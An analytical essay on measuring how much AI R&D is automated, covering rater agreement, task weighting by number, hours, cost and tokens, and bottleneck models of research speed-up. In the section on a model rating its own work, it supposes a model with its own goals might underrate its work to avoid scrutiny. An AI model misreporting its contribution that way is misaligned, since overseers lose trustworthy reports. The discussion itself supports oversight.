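A model can match staff ratings more often than staff match each other without being a more reliable rater. Suppose half of the staff would rate a task AL3, a quarter AL2 and a quarter AL4. A model that always gives the most common rating matches a randomly chosen member of staff 50% of the time. Two randomly chosen members of staff match each other 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² of the time, or 37.5%. The model scores higher because it gives the most common rating, and it would do so even if all the staff were wrong.

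The 97% figure for agreement within one level is weaker evidence than it seems, because ratings that bunch together on the scale are rarely far apart. If two raters picked levels at random in the August proportions (64% AL3, 26% AL4 and 10% AL2), they would differ by two levels only when one picked AL2 and the other AL4. That would happen about 5% of the time (2 × 0.10 × 0.26), so they would be within one level 95% of the time. They would also agree exactly 49% of the time. Real pairs of staff agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so their ratings must have been more spread out than that, which makes the 97% some evidence of real agreement. But it doesn't show that the share of tasks at AL4 is right, because that share depends on the border between AL3 and AL4. If every task the judge put at AL4 belonged at AL3 and its other ratings were correct, all its ratings would be within one level of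 the truth, but the true share at AL4 would be zero instead of 26%.

Staff ratings are not a solid standard for judging the model either. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the AI R&D section of a risk report that Anthropic published in February. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

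### What a one-level error does to the share

The rating of a single task can halve Laboratory A's automated share. Coding takes 450 of the laboratory's 1,000 weekly hours. If an inspector decides that engineers direct the agents closely enough for AL3, and the cut-off is AL4, the share falls from 90% to 45% with no change in the laboratory's work. If the inspector instead rated experiment design one level lower, the share would fall to 80%.

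A list of 542 nodes reduces this risk, since an average node holds less than 0.2% of the total. But scattered mistakes don't cancel out when more work lies on one side of the cut-off than on the other. Suppose a company truly has 64% of its work at AL3 and 26% at AL4, and the judge puts a fifth of the work at each level on the wrong side of the cut-off. This moves 12.8 points of work up from AL3 and 5.2 points down from AL4, so the measured share at AL4 is 33.6%, even though the judge favors neither level.

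The same reasoning works backwards from a published figure. Let T be the true percentage at AL4 and e the fraction of tasks that the judge misplaces in each direction. If AL3 and AL4 together make up 90% of the work, a measured 26% means that

$$26 = (1-e)\,T + e\,(90-T), \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = \frac{26-90e}{1-2e}$$

With an error rate of 5%, the true share is about 24%. It falls to 21% at an error rate of 10%, 13% at 20%, and about zero at 29%. At that last rate, a company where AI led none of the work would report that AI led a quarter of it.

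Claude and the staff differed by exactly one level in 38% of comparisons. Only some of those differences can have been between AL3 and AL4, and the model isn't always wrong when it disagrees with staff. Still, an error rate of 10% seems quite possible.

The February figure is somewhat reassuring. If, say, 30% of the work was at AL3 then, a judge that mistakenly promoted one in five of those tasks would have reported 6% at AL4. Anthropic reported less than 1%, so the judge probably made this mistake less often than that in February. Its error rate may have risen since, because tasks close to AL4 are harder to rate than tasks that have only just reached AL3. The share at AL4 still seems to have risen between February and August, since a jump from under 1% to 26% is hard to explain by rating errors alone. The exact August share is much less certain, which matters when the reported figure is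 26% and the rule applies at 25%.

### A model that rates its own work

Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, and it calls the index a prototype. Claude did the research, looked up how it was done, and assigned the level. Using separate copies for the last two jobs stops one agent from judging the evidence it chose, but copies of related models probably share blind spots.

The records can also overstate the agents' role. Wilmers and colleagues describe agents taking part in Slack chats and scheduling meetings at Anthropic, and Slack is one of the sources for the index. If an agent writes "I analysed the runs and recommend scaling up", the judge is assessing the agent's role from the agent's own account. The researcher who told the agent what to look for may have left no record. That would push ratings up, as would a person rewriting an agent's work without mentioning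 it.

Incentives could bias the ratings in either direction. A company selling AI may prefer a high figure, while one facing inspection above a threshold would prefer a low one. A model with its own goals might also rate its work low to avoid attention. The obvious check would be to compare its ratings with those of staff, but staff agree with each other only 35% of the time, so a small, consistent bias would be hard to detect.

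Automatic logs offer a better check on some questions. In a study of its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic had a model label the purpose of each session, then compared the labels with data the software records automatically. Over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code showed code changes. A similar check on the index could count how many times a person interrupted the agent, or how many lines of its code survived to the final version. Logs can't easily show who decided what the code was for, which is often what separates AL3 from AL4.

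Outsiders could also repeat the ratings. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor figures like these. METR published a separate study done at Anthropic in November 2026, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of progress and interviews with researchers, but he didn't list the task ratings. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, which is consistent with no work being rated AL5. Anthropic redacted much of the report, and McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check.

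### Ability, use and quality

"AI does this task" can mean that AI is able to do it, that the laboratory uses AI for it, or that AI does it well enough that nobody has to fix the result. The share of a laboratory's tasks that count as automated can differ greatly depending on which meaning is used.

Chan and colleagues warn that most existing data on research automation come from benchmarks, which measure ability and may not reflect what happens in real work. Use can lag behind ability because of habit, cost or security. Suppose Laboratory A bans agents from its main computing cluster after a break-in, and people go back to running the experiments. The agents' share of hours falls from 90% to 70%, but they are as capable as before and could resume the work as soon as the ban ended.

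Anthropic's index measures how much AI is used, since it comes from records of work. Anthropic says it would expect the numbers to shift if companies coordinated to slow frontier AI development. If the index fell during such a slowdown, the cause would be a change in how people work. A government worried about a sudden acceleration could therefore have more reason for concern about a laboratory that has highly capable AI but uses it little than the laboratory's share on the index suggests.

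AI can be capable of a task, and be used for it, without reliably getting good results. AL4 requires AI to complete most of a task under supervision, but an agent can do that and still get the answer wrong. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report tried to account for success in work in general. For each occupation, it weighted the tasks that Claude covers by how often Claude succeeds at them and how important they are to the job. This changed which jobs appeared to be most affected by AI.

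The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* gives the success rates from that report. On requests through the programming interface, which businesses build into their software, Claude succeeded about 60% of the time when the task would take a person under an hour and about 45% when it would take over five hours. The rate fell to 50% at about 3.5 hours. In ordinary chat, Anthropic estimated that the rate would not fall to 50% until tasks of about 19 hours, because users can correct the model as they go. The data are from November 2025, and newer models should do better, but the gap between the two settings matters more here. It suggests that moving a task from AL3 to AL5 can lower the quality of the work, because it removes the person who was catching the mistakes. Claude also judged its own success in these transcripts, so these rates have the same self-rating problem.

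A success rate can go straight into the formula. Let q be the fraction of AI's work on a task that needs no repair. The share then becomes

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,a_i\,q_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If q is 0.6 for all four kinds of work that AI does in Laboratory A, the automated share of hours falls from 90% to 54%. This calculation counts the failed 40% as not done at all, which understates automation if an engineer can fix a broken script faster than she could write one. If repairs take half as long as doing the work from scratch, people spend 90 hours a week on coding, down from 450 before automation. OpenAI's task-by-task success rates are closer to q than Anthropic's levels are, so the two companies' figures measure different things and can't be compared directly, even for tasks with the same name.

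## Weighting tasks by number, time and cost

Once each task has a mark, the automated share depends on how the tasks are weighted. Epoch AI's list has no weights, so a share calculated from it would count each of its sixty-odd tasks equally. The tasks in Laboratory A's table can be weighted by number (items), time (hours before automation) or cost.

Coding therefore consists of 50 programs, which take 450 hours at 9 hours each and cost $67,500 at $150 an hour. Research direction consists of one decision, which takes 40 hours and costs $24,000. Research direction gets a fiftieth of coding's weight by number, about an eleventh by time and more than a third by cost.

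Laboratory B does the same work as Laboratory A, and before automation its tasks took the same hours at the same pay. But after a break-in, it lets only people start and watch jobs on its computing cluster. AI does everything else, including generating ideas and directing the research.

| Weight | Work people keep in A | Automated share, A | Work people keep in B | Automated share, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
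| Number | 5 of 100 items | 95% | 25 of 100 items | 75% |
| Time | 100 of 1,000 hours | 90% | 200 of 1,000 hours | 80% |
| Cost | $42,000 of $172,000 | 75.6% | $20,000 of $172,000 | 88.4% |

A law requiring an inspection at 85% automation would send inspectors to A if it counted items or hours, and to B if it counted cost. The ranking reverses because ideas and decisions take few hours, but those hours are expensive.

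A government worried about AI improving itself beyond human control would probably want to visit B first, because AI chooses the goals there and people look after the machines. Cost weights put B first only because the invented laboratory pays so much for ideas and decisions. If every hour cost the same, weighting by cost would rank the two laboratories the same way as weighting by hours.

### Counting items

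To weight tasks by number, a laboratory chooses a unit for each kind of work and counts the finished units. Most of the data already exists, because the laboratory's code repository records every change and its chip-scheduling software records every run. So an inspector could repeat the count without interviewing anyone.

However, counting tasks gives a trivial script the same weight as a decision to abandon a project, and AI makes trivial scripts very easy to produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, and calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The company polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. One guess, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety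 organisation, is that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because much of the extra code has very little value.

Suppose AI starts writing eight times as many programs in both laboratories and nothing else changes. Each laboratory then finishes 450 items a week instead of 100. A's share by number rises from 95% to 99%, and B's from 75% to 94%, although AI has taken over no additional tasks in either laboratory.

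Task counts also rise for reasons unrelated to automation. OpenAI found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its computing power had also grown a great deal. Fixing the counts at an earlier date would exclude this growth, but a decision about research direction would still count no more than one program.

### Counting hours

Hours are easier to compare than items, because an hour of coding and an hour of analysis take up the same share of a person's working week. When people say that AI does 90% of the work, they usually mean something close to a share of hours. To calculate that share, a laboratory needs to know how its staff divided their time before AI took over, and few records of this exist.

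The best public account of how AI researchers worked before capable agents arrived is *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a report for Epoch AI based on hour-long interviews with eight researchers and engineers. Owen recruited people who had published at leading conferences or had similar experience, finding them through their papers, his professional contacts and referrals. Four had worked on large language models, either at frontier companies or on leading open models. The others worked on improving models after training, model architecture, or understanding how models work internally. Owen first asked about their daily work and how AI might automate it, then asked them to judge some proposed tests of AI's research ability.

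Six of the eight participants stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are extremely important to a project. One explained that the choice of topic largely determines how the rest of the project goes. Yet their descriptions suggested that this work takes little dedicated time, while all eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. One participant warned that automating a task could affect research much more, or much less, than one would expect from the hours spent on it. This objection applies to any weighting by time, because it gives an afternoon of crucial planning the same weight as an afternoon of routine debugging.

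The interviews also show how hard it is to measure the hours spent on each task. Owen couldn't say how long people spent on hypotheses, because that work overlaps with designing experiments and reading other people's papers. The answers also depended on the job. People who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while people involved in large training runs described it as a serious challenge. Senior participants did less engineering because they managed others. Weights from one team may therefore not suit another.

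The participants' forecasts have become outdated faster than their descriptions of the work. All eight expected AI to automate mainly implementation over the next five years, rather than hypotheses or analysis, and one called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Two years later, OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on their own at 58% of analysis tasks.

Chan and colleagues propose measuring hours directly. Software would use AI to sort the activity on a researcher's screen into categories. Eight of their suggested categories cover research work, such as writing code, reading papers and attending meetings, and three cover prompting AI, reviewing its output and debugging its behaviour. The company would report the mean and median percentage of time in each category and track them over time. A large shift from research work to these three categories would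 be strong evidence of automation.

Two features of the proposal would make Laboratory A's automated share hard to measure. One of the suggested categories combines designing experiments, which AI does there, with formulating hypotheses, which people do. Counting the combined 160 hours as human work puts the automated share at 80%, and counting them as AI work puts it at 96%. The software also can't record thinking that people do away from their desks, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, and people probably do more of that when forming ideas than when writing code. If Laboratory A's staff used to spend another 100 hours a week thinking about ideas in this way, the true share is 900/1,100, or 82%, instead of 90%.

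For ordinary occupations, Anthropic (2026) used time weights in the January edition of its Economic Index, alongside the adjustment for Claude's success rates. Each task's weight is how often a worker does it multiplied by how many hours it takes each time. The frequencies come from O\*NET's surveys and the hours from Anthropic's earlier estimates. Anthropic calls the result "effective AI coverage", the percentage of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully.

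Effective coverage often differs from the share of tasks covered. Claude covers only two of the nine tasks of data entry workers, but their effective coverage is among the highest because one of the two, reading and entering data, fills most of their day. Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks but not the most time-consuming one, hands-on research with laboratory equipment, so their effective coverage is less than half.

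Anthropic adds that a conversation about a task doesn't always replace the work. Teachers who use Claude for a lecture may still spend as long delivering it. A research director might discuss next quarter's priorities with Claude for an hour and then make every decision herself. Anyone applying the measure to AI R&D would have to check whether the hours spent on research direction had fallen.

### Counting cost

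Calculating cost weights requires the same data on hours, plus payroll records. Pay can be hard to measure because senior researchers at AI companies may receive much of it in stock. If the company's valuation doubled, the weight on research direction would rise and Laboratory A's automated share would fall, even though nobody's work had changed.

The best argument for cost weights comes from growth accounting, the part of economics that divides growth in output among its causes. Under Hulten's theorem, an economy's productivity growth is a weighted sum of its industries' productivity growth rates. According to *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018), each industry's weight is its output divided by the output of the whole economy.

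The same reasoning works for a laboratory. Suppose it spreads its budget so well that the last dollar buys the same amount of research in every task. One percent more of a task then adds research in proportion to what the laboratory spends on that task. If one percent more of everything also yields one percent more research, then

$$\frac{\Delta Y}{Y} \approx \sum_i s_i\,\frac{\Delta x_i}{x_i}$$

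where Y is the laboratory's research output, x is the amount of each task, and s is the task's share of total cost. Coding accounts for 39% of Laboratory A's costs, so one percent more coding would yield about 0.39% more research. Research direction accounts for 4% of the hours but 14% of the costs, so one percent more of it would yield 0.14%.

In Hulten's theorem, the weights add up to more than one because industries buy from each other, so an improvement in steel also helps car makers. Tasks in a laboratory also use each other's output. To avoid counting any work twice, the table includes only the pay of the people doing each task. If the cost of running experiments included the cost of writing their code, coding would be counted under both headings.

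The theorem's assumptions fit a laboratory poorly. Pay may not reflect what a decision is worth. If the head of research chooses a direction that makes the next model twice as good, the $24,000 paid for her 40 hours is a poor measure of that choice's value, and the laboratory can't buy more of her judgement at $600 an hour. The theorem also applies to small changes, and AI taking over all the coding would be a very large one. Importance weights are an attempt to measure, without relying on pay, how much each task contributes to research.

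Researchers nevertheless use these weights to estimate speed-ups. Anthropic's Economic Index weights the time saved on each task by the task's share of wages. On that basis, it estimated that AI at the level of late 2025 could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over a decade, before allowing for failures. METR (2026) used the share of time spent on coding instead when it estimated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. One of its models is

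$$Y = q_n^{\,\beta}\,q_o^{\,1-\beta}$$

where the two q's are the quantities of code and of everything else, and β is coding's share of time. If AI multiplies the code by eight and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8 to the power β. In Laboratory A, β would be 0.45 by time, which gives a factor of 2.5. Coding's share of cost, 0.39, would give 2.3.

Computing power raises a bigger problem, because chips are a large expense in frontier research. Suppose the chips for the invented laboratory's experiments cost $828,000 a week, which brings the total with staff to $1 million. That cost could be assigned to running experiments, where the chips are used, or to research direction, where someone decides how to use them.

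| Where the cost of chips goes | Automated share, A | Automated share, B |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 75.6% | 88.4% |
| Running experiments | 95.8% | 15.2% |
| Research direction | 13.0% | 98.0% |

Almost any result is possible if the weights include the cost of chips, so it seems better to leave chips out. A chip does the same calculations whether a person or an agent starts the run, so its cost has little to do with who does the task. Chips still matter a great deal to the speed of research, but they affect the output of both laboratories equally.

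Chan and colleagues suggest tracking computing separately, as the capital share of AI R&D spending, which is the cost of computing for R&D divided by all R&D spending, including staff. Companies already record these costs for budgets and taxes, so the share is easy to calculate. In the invented laboratory it starts at 83%. If A's agents do their four kinds of work with $30,000 of computing a week, staff cost falls to $42,000 and the capital share reaches 95%. The share would also reach 95% if the laboratory automated nothing and bought four times as many chips.

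Chan and colleagues recognise this ambiguity and would also ask companies how they divide computing among training, experiments, outside customers and their own agents. A rise in the agents' share would point to automation, but a rise in training alone would not. OpenAI already tracks some of this in detail. After it restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August 2026, the chips allotted to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, and a rise in work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

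The labour share of spending would not generally equal the share of tasks that people still do. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) derives that equality from a model in which each task receives a fixed fraction of spending, however cheap or expensive the task becomes. When spending can shift between tasks as prices change, the labour share also depends on wages and the cost of capital. A fall in the price of chips could then change the labour share even if people kept doing the same tasks.

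### Counting tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies charge by the number of tokens their models read and write. Software logs tokens automatically, so weighting tasks by tokens seems convenient because it needs no time sheets or surveys. The most detailed public figures come from the September 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*.

OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It wrote that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems.

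OpenAI sorted agent tokens into Epoch's six categories, and the number of tokens grew in every category between January and August 2026. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and technical help and run monitoring also rose noticeably. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the tokens that agents wrote. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell during the year and one team stopped holding them.

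By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The agents' total running time was below the research staff's total working time until June, but by mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects, and its figures cover most but not all agent use.

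OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Rating agents by tokens or running time alone would not have distinguished those that needed human help from those that finished the work alone.

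Tokens can't serve as weights in the task-share formula. People don't produce agent tokens, so every task people do has a weight of zero, and the automated share is 100% in any laboratory that uses agents. Comparing agents' running time with people's working time avoids this. With 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, agents account for 3.1/4.1, or 76%, of the combined time. By the time of OpenAI's November update, agents worked 5.7 workdays a day for each researcher, up from 0.5, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If the 3.1 and 5.7 figures are comparable, the agents' share had risen to 85%.

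An hour of an agent's running time isn't worth an hour of a researcher's. iXBT reports that over 10% of researchers were running at least 16 agents at once by mid-October. A researcher who runs sixteen agents on the same problem for an hour and keeps the best answer has used sixteen agent-hours for one result. Token counts could give planning too little weight, because Laboratory B's agents might write a whole quarter's research plan in fewer tokens than they use to watch one training run overnight. Token counts are more useful for showing which kinds of work researchers are starting to hand over to agents.

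### The date of the weights

The hours in Laboratory A's table date from before AI took over any of the work, and using them as weights gives an automated share of 90%. Staff now spend 100 hours a week on ideation and research direction and none on the other four kinds of work. If the laboratory used present staff hours as weights, the tasks that AI does would weigh nothing and the automated share would be 0%, even if staff spent the 900 hours they saved on more ideation. Time sheets and token logs are the two records the laboratory is most likely to keep, and for the same week they give automated shares of 0% and 100%.

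Supervision makes weighting by present hours even more confusing. If staff log 80 hours of checking AI's work under the four automated tasks, those tasks regain some weight and their share becomes 80/180, or 44%. If the agents improve and need only 20 hours of checking, the share falls to 20/120, or 17%, even though AI is doing more of the work unaided.

Present costs behave in a similar way. If A's agents use $30,000 of computing a week and its people cost $42,000, AI accounts for 42% of what the laboratory spends on the six kinds of work. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, AI's share falls to 7%. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes the same effect across an economy. Automating more tasks raises the share of income that goes to capital, but when goods or tasks can't easily replace each other, making the automated ones cheaper lowers that share.

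A laboratory can avoid these problems with base-date weights, which it fixes at a chosen date so that later changes in the share come only from automation. Statistical offices make a similar choice when they measure inflation. With a fixed basket, an office keeps pricing the goods that households bought in a starting year, so the index changes only when prices do. But the basket becomes outdated, and the office may still be pricing DVDs long after most households have switched to streaming. With a current basket, the office compares what the goods households buy now cost today with what they would have cost in the starting year. This keeps the basket up to date, but each value of the index then uses a different basket, so changes in the index partly reflect changes in what people buy.

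For Laboratory A, a fixed basket is the work it did before automation, and AI does 90% of it. A current basket is all the work it does now, valued at the hours people would need to do it by hand. If AI writes eight times as many programs as before, coding would weigh 3,600 hours instead of 450, and AI's share would be 4,050/4,150, or 98%. Weighting by present staff hours differs from both because tasks lose weight as AI takes them over, as if a price index dropped bread as soon as machines made it cheap.

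A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called measures of the fraction of work done by AI relatively useless because AI changes what work a company does. Writing code by hand is so expensive that even much faster programmers would write less of it than people with AI do. Laboratory A would never have paid for 3,600 hours of coding, so valuing the new programs at 9 hours each gives AI credit for work that the laboratory would not have ordered without it.

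This objection seems strong against the 98% figure but weaker against the 90% figure, which measures only AI's share of the work the laboratory used to do. The fixed basket, however, ignores new work altogether, so the share would still be 90% even if a tenth of the extra programs turned out to be valuable.

One alternative is to ask how much extra staff time would make up for a company losing its AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets "four times more productive" to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one without AI's help in which its technical staff worked four hours for every hour they work now. The company could choose a different mix of work in each situation.

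OpenAI similarly asked its staff what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In the November update, it reported a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of computing power when the question offered that instead. Taken literally, the first answer means that 60 people with agents are worth about as much as 100 without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The answers are guesses, and they measure the speed-up rather than the share of tasks. Still, the gain is far smaller than an outsider might expect on hearing that agents account for 85% of the combined working time.

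Even a fixed basket eventually needs replacing. When statistical offices change baskets, they can price the old and new ones side by side for a period, so that users can see how much of a change comes from the switch. A regulator could do the same with tasks. It could publish Laboratory A's share for one month both without the 80 hours of checking (90%) and with them (83%). Readers would then see that the seven-point drop came from the new list and not from people taking work back.

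The choice of base date also changes the result. If Laboratory A had fixed its weights after AI had taken over half the coding, they would leave out the 225 hours AI had already replaced, and the share today would be 675/775, or 87%. If it had waited until AI did all the coding, the share would be 450/550, or 82%. A company that wants to stay under a threshold therefore has a reason to choose a late date. Anthropic fixed the task list for its index in July 2026, after AI had taken on much of the company's coding, though the effect on the index depends on how Anthropic weights the tasks.

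An early date is hard to use because records are missing. Owen's interviews date from before capable agents, but they contain no data on hours. OpenAI has some records of working time, and reports in its update that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because of new hires and partly because existing staff moved to that work. But those figures divide staff by research area, and a regulator would also need to know how much of each week went on coding or analysis. Agents were already writing research code at OpenAI by January, so even complete records from that month would miss some of the work AI had taken over.

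Outsiders may not see the records that do exist. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments build confidential reporting systems, possibly publishing only industry totals. They list the capital share and the division of computing among the promising figures to start with. Industry totals could show that automation was rising, but applying a threshold to a single laboratory requires data on that laboratory's own hours and pay.

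## Why a small human remainder can set the pace

AI does 90% of the work in Laboratory A, measured in hours. Research there could be going ten times faster than it would without AI, or hardly any faster. This speed-up depends on how quickly AI does its part and how much of the work has to wait for people, which the 90% share doesn't measure.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project in Laboratory A used to take 1,000 hours, divided in the same proportions as the laboratory's week, with 900 hours on the four kinds of work that AI now does and 100 on the two that people still do. If AI does its part five times as fast as people did, and each step has to wait for the one before, the project now takes 180 hours of AI's time and 100 hours of people's. The total is 280 hours, so the project goes about 3.6 times faster.

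For any laboratory, let s be the share of the old hours that AI took over and x the number of times faster AI does that work. If the project used to take one unit of time, people's part still takes 1 − s and AI's part takes s/x, so

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/x}$$

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel. However large x becomes, the human work still takes 1 − s of the original time, so the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − s). Laboratory A can't speed up more than tenfold, even if AI does its 900 hours of work instantly.

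| Share of hours automated | AI 5 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% (Laboratory B) | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% (Laboratory A) | 3.6 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 50.3 | 100 |

The ceiling on the speed-up doubles whenever the human share of the work halves. Going from 80% to 90% automated doubles it, and so does going from 90% to 95%. Going from 90% to 99% raises it tenfold. The last few percentage points therefore matter most, provided that AI is much faster than people. If AI is only five times as fast, going from 90% to 99% raises the speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8. Two laboratories that had automated 90% and 99% of their work would both meet a threshold of 90%, though the second might be going five times as fast as the first.

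Laboratory B has the lower ceiling, but it could lift its ban on agents in the cluster at any time, and then no human work would be left to slow it down. Laboratory A can't remove its ceiling by changing a rule if its AI isn't good enough to choose ideas and directions.

### How far one task can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed set of tasks, but a real laboratory can change its methods when some work takes less effort. If experiments are easy to write and run, it can test twenty mediocre ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one kind of work can make up for too little of another. Bottlenecks are stronger when the elasticity is lower.

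Economists usually put the elasticity into a "constant elasticity of substitution" production function. With time shares as its weights, it is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i w_i\, q_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

- Y is the laboratory's research output compared with its output before automation, so it starts at 1.
- q is the amount of task i that gets done, also compared with before. If AI writes 100 times as much code, q for coding is 100.
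- w is the task's share of the hours before automation, such as 0.45 for coding and 0.04 for research direction.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution.
- The inner exponent, (σ − 1)/σ, is negative when σ is below 1. A task with a very large q then adds almost nothing to the sum, and the scarce tasks dominate it.
- The outer exponent undoes the inner one, so that doubling every task doubles output.

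Suppose AI multiplies its four kinds of work in Laboratory A by 100 while people do the same amount of ideation and direction as before. At an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents are −1, and output rises to 1/(0.1 + 0.9/100), or 9.2 times its earlier level. Jones (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that this is Amdahl's law again. If tasks can't replace each other at all (σ = 0), the scarcest task limits output, which doesn't rise. At an elasticity of 1, output rises by a factor of 100 to the power 0.9, or 63.

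| Elasticity of substitution | Output, human work unchanged | Output, all staff moved to ideation and direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 53 |
| 0.61 | 20 | 64 |
| 1 | 63 | 79 |
| No limit | 90 | 91 |

The bottom row treats tasks as interchangeable, so an extra hour of coding makes up for a missing hour of research direction. The same is true of a task share, which adds up weights, and of most benchmark scores. Jones notes that the percentage of questions a model gets right is an ordinary average, which suits an exam but not a rocket or software that one mistake can ruin.

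### Moving staff to the remaining tasks

The middle column of the table wastes the 900 hours a week that AI freed. If everyone in Laboratory A worked on ideas and direction instead, the staff could do ten times as much of both. Output would then rise up to ten times even if tasks can't replace each other at all, because AI can easily supply ten times the code, runs and analysis to match. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the general ceiling for a laboratory that moves its staff this way. If α is the automated share of the work and AI labour is unlimited, output can rise by a factor of

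$$(1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

For Laboratory A this is 10 at an elasticity of 0, 100 at 0.5 and about 370 at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses.

All of this assumes that the people AI replaced can do the remaining work. Suppose the laboratory's engineers can produce ideas but can't decide what the laboratory should pursue. Ideation then rises 16-fold, from 60 hours to 960, while research direction stays at 40. At an elasticity of 0.5, output is 19 times what it was, compared with 53 times if the engineers could do both. At an elasticity of 0, output doesn't rise at all. Moving staff would be easier in Laboratory B, since a researcher who used to design experiments can probably learn to start and watch them.

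Checking AI's work also uses up the freed hours. Suppose it takes 80 hours to check the AI output in the amount of research the staff used to do in a week, and that checking grows in proportion to research. Together with the 100 hours of work still left to people, each of those former weeks of research then needs 180 human hours, so a staff with 1,000 hours a week can do at most about 5.6 of them in a week. Faster AI wouldn't raise this limit, but more reliable AI would.

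The amount of AI labour also limits output. Laboratory A has 25 full-time staff if each works 40 hours a week. If its chips can run agents that do the work of 100 researchers, the laboratory has the labour of 125 people, and Tadepalli shows that its output can't exceed five times the old level, however many kinds of work AI can do. Teaching the agents another task would only divide the same labour among more tasks. The ceiling of 10 matters once the agents can do the work of at least 225 people.

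### The O-ring model and weak links

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a model of bottlenecks based on the quality of work instead of its quantity. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, the value of a product depends on the chances of getting each task right, multiplied together. If each of Laboratory A's six kinds of work goes right 80% of the time, 0.8⁶, or 26%, of projects succeed. If AI does its four kinds of work perfectly, 64% succeed, and every remaining failure comes from a bad idea or a bad choice of direction, which working faster doesn't fix.

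Because the tasks' success rates multiply, the people who remain also become more valuable as AI improves. When each of the other tasks goes right 80% of the time, raising research direction from 80% to 90% adds about 3 successes per 100 projects. Once AI does its four tasks perfectly, the same improvement adds 8.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea of weak links to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). When some industries become far more productive, their products become cheap, and a growing share of spending goes to the industries that haven't improved. This Baumol effect is why live orchestras have become so expensive compared with recorded music. According to Tadepalli, they emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth, since fast progress on some tasks can't keep total output growing while essential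 tasks lag behind. Similarly, one percent more human direction in a laboratory comes to matter more than one percent more code.

Benjamin Jones's 2025 model applies this to research teams. A team divides a fixed budget between machine work and human work, at given prices, in the way that helps its research most. Three quantities determine how fast research goes: the share of tasks that AI does, how productive AI is at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Jones expresses the strength of the bottlenecks as θ = (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, so θ = −1 means an elasticity of 0.5. He assumes that staff currently get two thirds of research spending.

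With θ at −1 and infinitely productive AI, he finds that research speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{\left(\tfrac{2}{3}h\right)^2}$$

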